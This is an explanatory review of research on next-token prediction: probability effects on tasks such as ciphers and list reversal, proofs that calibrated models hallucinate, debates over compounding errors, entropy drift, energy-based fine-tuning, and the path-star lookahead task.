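A language model may reverse a list of words more accurately when the result reads like an ordinary sentence, even though every list has exactly one correct reversal. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted this from the training objective and tested it on five models. GPT-4 reversed 97% of lists correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. When it decoded a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, its accuracy was 51% for probable answers and 13% for improbable ones.

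One way to understand this is as a calculation that combines two sources of evidence. Suppose the model's imperfect decoding makes the right word four times as likely as a rival, but the rival is 20 times as common in that position in ordinary text. Together, these make the rival five times as likely as the right word. If the decoding were certain, the frequency of the words wouldn't matter. So the effect should be largest when a model can only partly do the task, and shrink as the model improves.

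How common the task is also affects accuracy. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare form. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts, and they claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that the models are incapable of the harder ones.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reinforcement learning had trained to reason at length before answering. The results for the cipher were:

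| Model | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| o1-preview | 92% | 47% |

The newer model, o1-preview, did much better in both cases, but the difference between the two cases remained large. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. The effect of task rarity nearly disappeared at first. The model scored 100% on forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on forming them from the second letters. The effect returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

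McCoy and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect could arise while the model writes its reasoning or when it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. They propose handing such tasks to a program that doesn't use probabilities. They tested a preview from September 2024, and the gap may be smaller in current reasoning models. *CipherBank* (2025) found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, still made many errors on some ciphers, especially in decoding names. Names are hard to predict from context, so low probability could also explain these errors, but the benchmark wasn't designed to test this.

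### Must a well-fitted model make false statements?

Similar sentences help little with some facts. A model can learn from other people's biographies that a date should follow "She was born on", but not which date. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. They prove that a model whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning roughly that they match the data overall, must make false statements about these facts even if its training text contains no errors. The rate of false statements is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

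In any random sample, the share of items that appear only once estimates how much of the source is missing from the sample. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a corpus has a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. A model that matches the source will also make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It has no evidence for these dates, so about 364 out of 365 of those statements will be wrong.

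Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument, which compares writing statements with judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the much larger set of plausible errors. A test contains valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the data, and an equal number of errors, drawn evenly from E. The model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

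rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the data give them.

The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the accepted share of E can't exceed the model's total probability for those errors. The valid statements that the judge rejects have a total probability in the data at most δ above the model's total probability for everything below the threshold. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that model total, since each has a probability below 1/|E|, and errors contribute the rest. The accepted share of E and the rejected share of the valid data add up to twice the judge's error rate, and rearranging gives the bound.

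If a model's probabilities misclassify 10% of the statements in the test, the model must write errors about 20% of the time, minus the two small terms. Kalai and colleagues argue that next-token training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by one factor would reduce the loss. Keeping δ small requires much less than matching every frequency, so the mismatches Izzo found on individual prefixes don't refute the argument.

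The bound is uninformative for yes-or-no questions, which have as many valid answers as errors. It also doesn't explain errors about facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles are often repeated, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a failure to memorise. The argument doesn't cover arithmetic either, because a model can learn a rule for it. The bound is also only a minimum. Izzo found that Pythia usually didn't memorise a continuation it had seen once, so a real model may also be wrong about many of the facts that appeared in its training text.

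A model could say "I don't know" instead of making a false statement. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and note that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise declines would never make a false statement. Such a program is a poor model of text, so the "must" in the 2024 title applies to models that fit their data well. The argument also does not apply to a system that looks up the birthday and adds it to the prefix, as long as the search finds it.

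Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. On these tests, a correct answer gets one point, while an error and "I don't know" both get zero, so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

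The pretraining loss creates a similar pressure. Biographies state birthdays and rarely say that the author doesn't know them. If a model moved 90% of the probability it assigns to dates to an admission of ignorance, its loss on each date in a biography would rise by 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten.

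## Do errors compound once the model reads its own output?

When a model writes the wrong birth date, that date becomes part of the prefix, and the model may use it a few sentences later to calculate the wrong age. During training with teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the preceding training text, never from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. It can lead to a decline in quality, which they call error amplification.

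Many of the prefixes a model generates never occurred in training, so the quality of its predictions after them depends on what it learned from similar prefixes. This would not hurt a perfect model, because the text it generates would have the same distribution as real text. Compounding therefore requires some initial error in the model, and the dispute is about how fast a small error grows as the text gets longer.

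### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun argues that compounding errors doom autoregressive language models. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slides, in which each token has some probability e of taking the answer "outside of the set of correct answers". If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.01, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance of being correct.

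The next table adds a smaller error rate and a hypothetical model that can recover. This model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token, and once off track it gets back with probability 0.05 at each token.

| Length in tokens | No error, e = 0.01 | No error, e = 0.001 | On track at the end, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 83% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 83% |

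Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its assumptions.

LeCun's wording allows for a set of correct answers, though critics sometimes say he assumes only one. He counts a token as an error only if no correct answer is possible after it, so the size of the set determines e. If a sentence has 20 good translations, a token that differs from the reference translation is often the start of another good one. The training loss doesn't measure how often errors in LeCun's sense occur, because it also counts harmless differences in wording.

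The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every position. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Without these assumptions, the chain rule gives the probability of a correct answer as exactly (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ), where eₜ is the chance that token t makes a fatal error, given that no earlier token did. This product still shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer, unless the later eₜ keep falling.

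Independence matters more when someone estimates e by counting wrong tokens in finished text. Suppose 200-token answers contain two wrong tokens on average. If the errors are independent, about 13% of answers have none. If each first mistake leads to nine more, the errors come in runs of ten, with an average of one run per five answers, and about 82% of answers have no errors. So if mistakes cause further mistakes, the average error rate is higher than the rate at which the model makes a mistake after correct text.

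The assumption that errors are permanent has drawn the most criticism. In the discussion on the LessWrong forum page *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant argues that a model reasoning in writing can notice and correct its mistakes, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that models routinely write coherent texts of thousands of tokens.

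Whether this answers LeCun depends on what has to be correct. If only the final answer counts, a wrong step that the model later corrects does no harm, and the last column of the table applies. If every line has to be right, as in a program that runs from top to bottom, the mistake remains because the basic generation loop never deletes a token. The objection also shows only that recovery is possible. With a recovery chance of 0.001 per token instead of 0.05, the made-up model would be on track only about 9% of the time in the long run. Miranda therefore proposes to test whether a model with recoverable errors fits results from real systems in which a checking program guides generation better than (1 − e)ⁿ does.

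Next-token training can teach a model to recover from mistakes only if the training text contains examples of it. Forum threads and worked solutions sometimes include a mistake followed by its correction, but edited prose mostly doesn't. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own rollouts, including those in which it made a mistake and recovered.

### What imitation learning predicts

Engineers met the same problem when they trained self-driving cars on recordings of human drivers. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's actions from recordings. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's next action from the expert's situation. Next-token training is a special case of behaviour cloning in which the situation is the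 prefix, the action is the next token and the expert is whoever or whatever produced the text.

In the older theory, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces to Ross and Bagnell in 2010, errors grow with the square of the length. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's path with probability ε at each of H steps, and then loses one point for every step that remains. A departure loses about H/2 points on average, and the chance of one is about εH, so the expected number of points lost is about εH²/2. With ε at 0.0001, that is 2 points for 200 steps and 8 points for 400. One remedy is to have the expert label the situations the learner gets into, so that the learner also sees how to recover.

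Foster and colleagues show that the square is often avoidable without such labels. They consider learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the next-token loss. In the simplest case, the expert always has exactly one right action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average score then falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the highest possible total score, |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from, and n is the number of recorded sequences. The length H does not appear. If there are a million possible models, 14,000 recordings and a score between 0 and 1 for the whole sequence, the shortfall is at most 0.01 with 95% probability, whether the sequences have 200 steps or 20,000. For a network with billions of weights, log|Π| is far too large for the bound to be useful as a number, but the result about length still holds.

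The proof counts a whole sequence as lost as soon as the learner and the expert disagree once. Until then, both have taken the same actions and are in the same situation, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever one is acting. What happens afterwards on unfamiliar prefixes therefore can't make the bound worse. Longer sequences give the learner more chances to disagree but also more steps to learn from, and the two effects cancel if the learner uses the same weights at every step.

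This conflicts with LeCun's formula only if e, the error rate per token, stays fixed as the texts get longer. In the theory, e falls in inverse proportion to the length of the training sequences, so the chance of an error anywhere in the sequence doesn't grow.

The guarantee holds only if one of the available models matches the expert exactly, longer sequences don't need a more complex model, and R stays fixed. If every token can earn a point, R equals H, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length. Real text is harder because many different tokens can be right. For an expert that varies its actions, the shortfall is at worst on the order of R × √(log|Π|/n). Length still makes no difference if the whole text gets one score. But the number of training texts needed to keep the total shortfall below a fixed amount can grow with the square of the length when every token can earn a point.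 Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even a learner that can consult the expert can't avoid this.

Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory for a simulated walking figure and for an Atari game, where sequences of 500 steps instead of 50 did not noticeably increase the shortfall. In the one language task, small transformers learned to close brackets in the right order, so that "([()]){}" is correct and "([)]" is not. With the number of training sequences fixed, longer sequences led to more failures. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because longer bracket sequences need a more complex model. As evidence, they show that an indirect measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, grew with length. Ordinary text probably resembles the bracket task more than the walking one, since a longer document usually has more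 to keep track of.

### When no available model fits the data

Next-token training can amplify errors when no setting of the model's weights reproduces the distribution that the training text came from. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, which could arise when a network of limited size has to model all the text on the internet or when a small model learns from a larger one.

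Suppose texts have 1,000 tokens, and training can favor one of two imperfect models. Model A is exactly right about 99.99% of texts but gives every token in the rest a tenth of its true probability. Model B is slightly wrong about every token. Model A would go wrong in at most about one rollout in 10,000. But each of the rare texts adds 1,000 × log 10, or about 2,300, to its loss, so its average loss per text is 0.23 above the minimum. Training will therefore favor Model B whenever B's errors add less than 0.23 per text, even though they affect everything B generates. For texts twice as long, the limit is twice as high. Training can favor Model B because the forward KL divergence heavily penalizes giving real text too little probability.

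Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution P over whole texts and the real distribution Q, which is the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all texts x. When this distance is small, the model's texts are on average nearly as good as real ones by any bounded measure of quality. They prove that even when some available model has a squared distance of at most ε², next-token training can select one whose squared distance is on the order of ε²H, which grows with the text length H until it levels off at a constant. LeCun's formula follows a similar pattern. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in n tokens is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is close to en until it approaches one. So errors can compound in theory, but this depends on a mismatch between the model and the data as well as on writing one token at a time.

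The training data contain enough information to keep error from growing with text length. A different method compares candidate models by the probabilities they give to whole texts, and limits how much any single text can count against a model. Its error stays within a constant factor of the best candidate's at any text length. But the method requires finding the model that performs best in its least favorable comparison with another candidate, which is impractical for large networks.

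Computationally efficient methods seem unable to do much better than next-token training in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when a method minimises a sum of separate losses for each token, its error can grow in proportion to the sequence length, H. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid substantial error growth, even for a simple model with fixed features. Learning K tokens at a time reduces the factor from H to H/K, at least with a vocabulary of two tokens, but the computation increases steeply with K.

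These results have limits that make them less discouraging for practice. The first proof uses models with separate weights for each position, unlike transformers, and an example in which the best available model is almost perfect. The second doesn't apply when the learner can see the expert's probabilities, as in distillation. It also doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm whose error grows with, say, the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether their definition of a poor fit is right for pretraining.

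### Entropy rises as the text grows

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) looked for compounding errors in model-generated text in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They averaged the negative log-probability that a model gives each token, both over real text and over the model's own samples. The first average is the ordinary loss, and the second is the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is as it writes. The two are equal for a perfect model, but they can also be equal for an imperfect one. If the entropy is higher than the loss, the model is more uncertain as it writes than its loss on real text justifies, and earlier studies found that such text becomes incoherent.

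They tested base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a text and continued it by plain sampling for up to 1,024 tokens. On real text, the loss stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end. On the models' own text, the entropy per token kept rising, so the gap between entropy and loss widened with length.

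This higher entropy is direct evidence that generated text drifts away from real text. It also counts against LeCun's assumption that e is constant, though an e that rises would make his conclusion more pessimistic. But higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, because a model can also be uncertain when many good continuations are possible. The setting also matters, since Yang and Holtzman found that the number of plausible next tokens often falls as a response goes on.

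Larger models did barely better than smaller ones on ordinary text. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap as a power of model size and found an exponent of around −0.05 for articles and stories and about −0.3 for code. Reducing the gap by a factor of ten would take a ten-billion-fold increase in model size with an exponent of −0.1, and an increase of about 2,000 times with −0.3. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster than the older ones, possibly because their training data were less diverse, but most developers haven't published enough detail to check this.

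A simple theory gives similar exponents. Suppose a model derails whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of generating such a token falls with the number of training tokens m as m^(1/α − 1). For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and extra data barely helps, because a larger corpus also contains new rare tokens. For the code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times as much data would make derailing a tenth as likely. The match is suggestive, but it covers only three datasets, and the theory treats tokens as independent draws, which a real model doesn't.

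Developers can lower the entropy with a lower temperature, truncated sampling or post-training, which is partly why assistants can write long, coherent answers. These methods also make the text less varied, because they suppress less likely tokens, some of which human writers use. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning both raised the loss on real text. In some of the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy fell too far, to below their loss on real text.

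### A correction that uses future entropy

Braverman and colleagues proved earlier that the power distribution, which Karan and Du used for reasoning, lowers the entropy to the correct level without raising the loss if the power is well chosen. But computing this distribution exactly requires a sum over all possible texts.

Cao and colleagues replace that sum with an estimate of future entropy, the total uncertainty of everything the model would write after a given token. The new probability of token v at position t is proportional to

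exp((1 + αₜ) × log p(v) − αₜ × F(v))

where p(v) is the original probability, F(v) is the future entropy after v, and αₜ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, with future entropies of 2 and 5. With αₜ at 0.1, the first token's probability rises to 0.57 and the second's falls to 0.43. An ordinary temperature would leave them equal.

The procedure starts at the last position and works backwards, since the future entropy at each position depends on the corrections after it. At each position it chooses the αₜ that gives the lowest loss on real text. Setting αₜ to zero leaves the model unchanged, so the correction doesn't have to raise the loss. The proof shows that the entropy also ends up close to the loss if a trained predictor can estimate future entropy accurately.

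That assumption is plausible, but the procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. With 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need 50 million predictors, each trained on many sampled continuations. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and offer it as proof that coherence doesn't have to reduce variety.

### Training on rollouts by matching features

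A more practical approach is to change training so that the model also learns from its own output. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Energy-Based Fine-Tuning, which still uses real text as a guide but compares whole passages instead of single tokens.

The model reads a real prefix and generates several continuations of eight tokens each. A frozen copy of the original model then reads each continuation, along with the real one, and turns it into a feature vector made from its internal activity at three depths. The aim is for the average vector of the generated continuations to match that of real ones. If φ(y) is the vector of the real continuation and φ(ŷⱼ) is that of the j-th of n generated ones, the basic reward for the j-th is

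2 φ(ŷⱼ) · φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) × Σ φ(ŷⱼ) · φ(ŷₖ)

where the sum runs over the other generated continuations. The first term rewards similarity to the real continuation, even when the wording differs. The second penalises similarity to the other generated ones, which discourages the model from always writing the same safe passage. A policy-gradient update then makes the continuations with high rewards more likely.

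Jelassi and colleagues compared this method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing tests. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it on programming questions with solutions. These are the best results they report for each method:

| Training | Next-token loss on new text | Feature mismatch | Problems solved, greedy choice | Problems solved in 16 samples |
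|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| Energy-Based Fine-Tuning | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

Without running any tests, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning solved about as many problems as reinforcement learning. It also improved the model's fit to real text, while reinforcement learning made the fit much worse. The difference in fit was smaller when reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model. In that case, reinforcement learning reached a next-token loss of 0.389 and solved 52.9% of problems with one random sample per problem, compared with 51.0% for Energy-Based Fine-Tuning.

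The method also beat supervised fine-tuning on the next-token loss, which is surprising because supervised fine-tuning minimises that loss directly. The 0.207 figure seems to come from a run that also included some next-token training. With feature matching alone, the loss was about 0.25, still below 0.289. Jelassi and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that both objectives have the same optimum, the true distribution of the text, and that their version of feature matching approximates the next-token loss for whole passages when the model is already close to that optimum.

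It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from less compounding. After supervised fine-tuning, the feature mismatch grew with the length of the text. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) call this increase "a genuine calibration failure" in their blog post *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, but their paper says that some of it would appear even with a perfect model, because longer texts vary more. Comparing methods at the same length gives better evidence. Energy-Based Fine-Tuning had the lowest mismatch at every length, and its advantage grew with length. Since it trained on only eight generated tokens at a time, the benefit must have carried over to much longer text.

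On raw Python code, which has no tests for reinforcement learning to use, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning and supervised fine-tuning had almost the same next-token loss and feature mismatch. Yet with greedy decoding, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning solved 54.8% of the problems, compared with 50.4% for supervised fine-tuning, so a better match to real text can't explain all of that gain.

Larger models benefited too. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, greedy accuracy rose from 37% to 60% for a model with 3 billion weights and from 55% to 69% for one with 7 billion. Each update takes longer than in supervised fine-tuning because the model has to generate text, so Jelassi and colleagues recommend using the method after ordinary next-token training.

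## Can next-token training fail to teach choices that depend on later text?

A program that checks a model's output and backs up after mistakes can limit compounding errors, but only if the model usually predicts a good next token after correct text. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing sometimes fails to teach a model to do this. Their example is a lookahead task, in which the model can choose an early token correctly only by working out later tokens first.

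### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one start node and several separate paths leading away from it. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the start and a goal, which is the last node on one of the paths. The model has to write the path from the start to the goal.

Here is a small example with three paths, in which the start is 10 and the goal is 52:

- 10 → 4 → 27 → 61
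- 10 → 35 → 8 → 52
- 10 → 19 → 73 → 46

The model gets only a shuffled list of edges, such as 8→52, 10→19, 4→27, 73→46, 10→35, 27→61, 10→4, 35→8, 19→73. The correct answer is the path 10, 35, 8, 52. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards from the goal, 52, because only one edge leads into each node. The edge into 52 comes from 8, and the edge into 8 comes from 35, so the first step from 10 must be to 35.

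Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each node from the real path so far:

| Real path so far | Next node | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | Trace back from 52 to 8 to 35 |
| 10, 35 | 8 | Find the edge that starts at 35 |
| 10, 35, 8 | 52 | Find the edge that starts at 8 |

After the first step, the model can predict every node with a single lookup and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

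The shortcut gives the right answer on real paths, so using it lowers the loss, but it makes the first node harder to learn. Predicting 8 could have taught the model to trace back one step from the goal, which is half of the procedure for finding 35. But once the model predicts 8 by looking up 35, its loss on 8 is close to zero, and the gradient no longer pushes it to learn the backward step. The model then has to learn the whole procedure from the loss on the first node alone.

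Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is very hard because the loss on that node is all-or-nothing. Suppose the network could learn any of ten simple lookups for each step, and only one is right. A path of five nodes, including the start, needs three steps back from the goal, which makes 1,000 combinations, and a path of 20 nodes needs 18 steps, which makes 10¹⁸. A combination with one wrong step ends at an unrelated node, so its loss is no better than if every step were wrong, and gradient descent has no signal to guide it toward the right combination. The argument is informal, and they point out exceptions. For example, a network that tends to repeat the same lookup at every step would have only ten possibilities to try.

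### What the models learned

They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network with a different design. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with new node labels and a new edge order each time, and the test graphs had the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

| Paths | Nodes per path | Guessing a path | Ordinary training | Whole path from the prompt | Reversed path |
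|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Ordinary training never did noticeably better than guessing, and the other two models also failed. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the models followed that path to its end at least 95.9% of the time, except on graphs with 20 paths, where they struggled to fit even the training data. When the small transformer was given the correct first node, it nearly always reached the goal, even on paths of 40 nodes. The models therefore failed at choosing the first node, not because errors built up along the path.

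When GPT-2 Large was trained to predict only the first node, its accuracy was still about chance, at 50.2% with two paths and 18.9% with five. This supports the paper's explanation that the shortcut harms training by leaving the model to learn the first node in isolation.

For the reversed version, the training answer in the example is 52, 8, 35, 10. The model can find each node with a single lookup from the one before it, so the first step is no longer hard. This is still next-token training with teacher forcing, and its success shows that these networks can learn to trace the path backwards. A model that wrote out the backward trace before its answer would face the same easy task. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that training on such intermediate steps would help, but question where those steps would come from in less structured tasks, such as writing stories.

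The column headed "Whole path from the prompt" gives results for teacherless training, which replaces the real answer in the model's input with dummy tokens. The model has to predict every node in the answer without being given any of the answer, so it can't use the shortcut. This is a form of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several future tokens at once. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then worked back. But teacherless training is a harder objective. It failed on the longest paths and on graphs with 20 paths, and the models trained from scratch succeeded only once, when the small transformer solved the simplest graph.

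### How much of the failure is due to teacher forcing?

Blondel and colleagues defend the next-token loss on the grounds that its minimum is right, even if training may not reach it. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, a model could also get close to the minimum on the training data by memorising the first node for each of the 200,000 graphs. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, ruled this out by generating new graphs throughout training. With five paths, a model that guesses has a loss of at least log 5, or 1.61, on the first node, while a model that traces back from the goal has a loss of zero. Frydenlund's small transformers still didn't learn the lower-loss solution, even on graphs with only nine nodes and after 100 million examples.

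However, small changes to the task can make it learnable. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) had already found settings where teacher forcing worked, and concluded that part of the difficulty comes from how the task is represented. The 2025 paper calls the claim that next-token training is insufficient "unfounded, or at least extremely limited" and gives several examples.

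One change, made only to the prompt, let models learn the task even though the shortcut was still fully available. Frydenlund mixed the edges of different paths but kept each path's own edges in sequence. In a fully shuffled list, the edge 35→8 may come before or after 8→52. A transformer of this kind can pass information only forward through the text, so it has to learn a different way of connecting the two edges for each order.

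Another change is to hide some of the real answer during training or replace it with random nodes. In the example, if 35 is hidden, the model can no longer use it to look up 8 and has to find 8 by tracing back one step from 52. Finding 35 takes that step and one more. On longer paths, hiding nodes creates problems that need one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and learning each one makes the next easier to learn.

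A third change alters the targets, so that at each position the model is trained to rank the remaining nodes of the path in order, above all other nodes. The loss at the first step then depends on the whole path, although the input still includes the real preceding nodes. Ranking the remaining nodes in order worked better than giving them equal weight.

Frydenlund attributes the original failure to too much supervision. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict most of the answer's tokens with single lookups, and only one token is left to teach path-finding. The model needs a way to break the hard problem into easier ones, and blocking the shortcut is only one way to provide that.

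The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Both find that models don't learn the unaltered task, and both explain this by what the real answer reveals. Masking is also a milder version of teacherless training. The edge-order result is a stronger objection, because reordering the edges leaves the answer and the shortcut unchanged. If reordering a list in the prompt makes the task learnable, the original failure can't show that teacher forcing is unable to teach planning in general. But these changes don't remove the difficulty entirely. Masking worked less well as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund reports the same pattern for the other methods. Frydenlund also cites work by Saparov and colleagues in which transformers learned to search small graphs but struggled with larger ones.

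### When the graph is stored in the weights

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception to Nagarajan's earlier result. The researchers used one very large path-star graph for all the training examples instead of putting a new graph in each prompt. Some examples taught the model single edges. In others, the model received the last node of a path and had to produce the whole path from the start. The researchers trained it on 75% of the complete paths and tested it on the rest, for which it had seen only the separate edges.

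Next-token training now worked. Transformers and Mamba models reached up to 100% accuracy on the first node of unseen paths, some ten steps long, in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. They did so even when the training on paths scored only the first node, so the later nodes gave no help. When the same study repeated the original version, with the graph in the prompt, the models still failed.

To explain the difference, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare two ways a network could remember a graph. It could give every node an unrelated vector and store the edges as a table of linked pairs. Finding the first node of a path would then take a chain of lookups, which makes the original task so hard. Or it could give nodes on the same path vectors that point in similar directions. It would then only have to choose the neighbour of the start whose vector is most like the goal's, which takes one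 comparison however long the path is.

The trained networks had the second kind of arrangement. The vector for a path's last node was closer to the vector for that path's first node than to the vectors for other paths' first nodes. When the researchers prevented training from changing the vectors, the models failed.

More surprisingly, the arrangement also appeared in networks trained only on single edges. A table of linked pairs would have fitted those edges just as well, and it is easier to find. On a tiny graph, gradient descent could fit the edges with a table in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. Fitting single edges doesn't require any information about whole paths, and the researchers say they can't fully explain why the networks develop the arrangement.

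This weakens an important part of the original argument. Bachmann and Nagarajan reasoned that learning the first step in isolation would require a search that grows exponentially with the length of the path. Here, models learned such a step on paths of up to ten steps, so losing the later supervision is not enough to make a task unlearnable. Learning also depends on whether the network can replace the chain of steps with something simpler. It can do this for a fixed graph because it has thousands of updates to arrange the nodes. It has no such opportunity when a graph first appears in a prompt, and the original result still holds in that case.

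There is only weak evidence that the stored graph is a good model of the facts a language model learns in pretraining. The large graphs required training on every edge in both directions, whereas ordinary text often states a fact in only one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also report that pretrained models have had mixed success with questions that combine two stored facts, such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" Their own experiments used small networks and no natural language.

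### Tasks with many right answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to open-ended tasks, in which a model should produce many different answers, all valid and new. One of its examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question, because "sneakers" is the link between shoes and spies.

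They turned this into four small tasks:

| Task | What the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two nodes, followed by a parent node linked to both |
| Triangle discovery | Three nodes that are all linked to one another |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of edges that form one circle |
| Line construction | A shuffled list of edges that form one line |

In the two discovery tasks, the links belong to a fixed graph that the model has to learn from its training examples. The construction tasks have no stored graph, and the model has to invent a new arrangement. Two lists count as the same if they differ only in the names of the nodes.

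The measure of originality is the number of distinct valid outputs that don't appear in the training data, divided by the total number of outputs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 600 are valid. If 200 of these are copies of training examples and another 100 repeat other new answers, 300 distinct new answers remain and the score is 0.3. The measure covers only novelty that a program can check, and Nagarajan and colleagues don't claim that it captures creativity in a wider sense.

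Sibling discovery shows how teacher forcing could make learning less efficient. During training, the model sees both siblings before it predicts the parent, so it can easily predict the parent as the node they have in common, which is the same kind of shortcut as in the path-star task. Training then does little to teach the model to choose a parent before writing the siblings. The model instead learns which second sibling tends to follow which first one. If a parent has 50 children, there are 50 links between parent and child to learn but 2,450 ordered pairs of siblings. Next-token training is therefore expected to need more data, but it should still succeed with enough.

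In experiments that support this claim, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small pretrained model from Google, with either the next-token loss alone or a multi-token objective that mixes that loss with teacherless training. Both versions wrote their answers one token at a time. The multi-token objective improved the originality score on all four tasks, by nearly a factor of five on the two discovery tasks. The scores differed mainly because the model trained only on the next token copied far more of its training examples.

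The gain depended on the model. For a transformer with 86 million weights, teacherless training helped much less or not at all. A diffusion model of similar size, which learns to restore many missing tokens together, scored up to five times as high as the next-token model. But the two models also generate text differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the advantage of multi-token training to shrink with more data.

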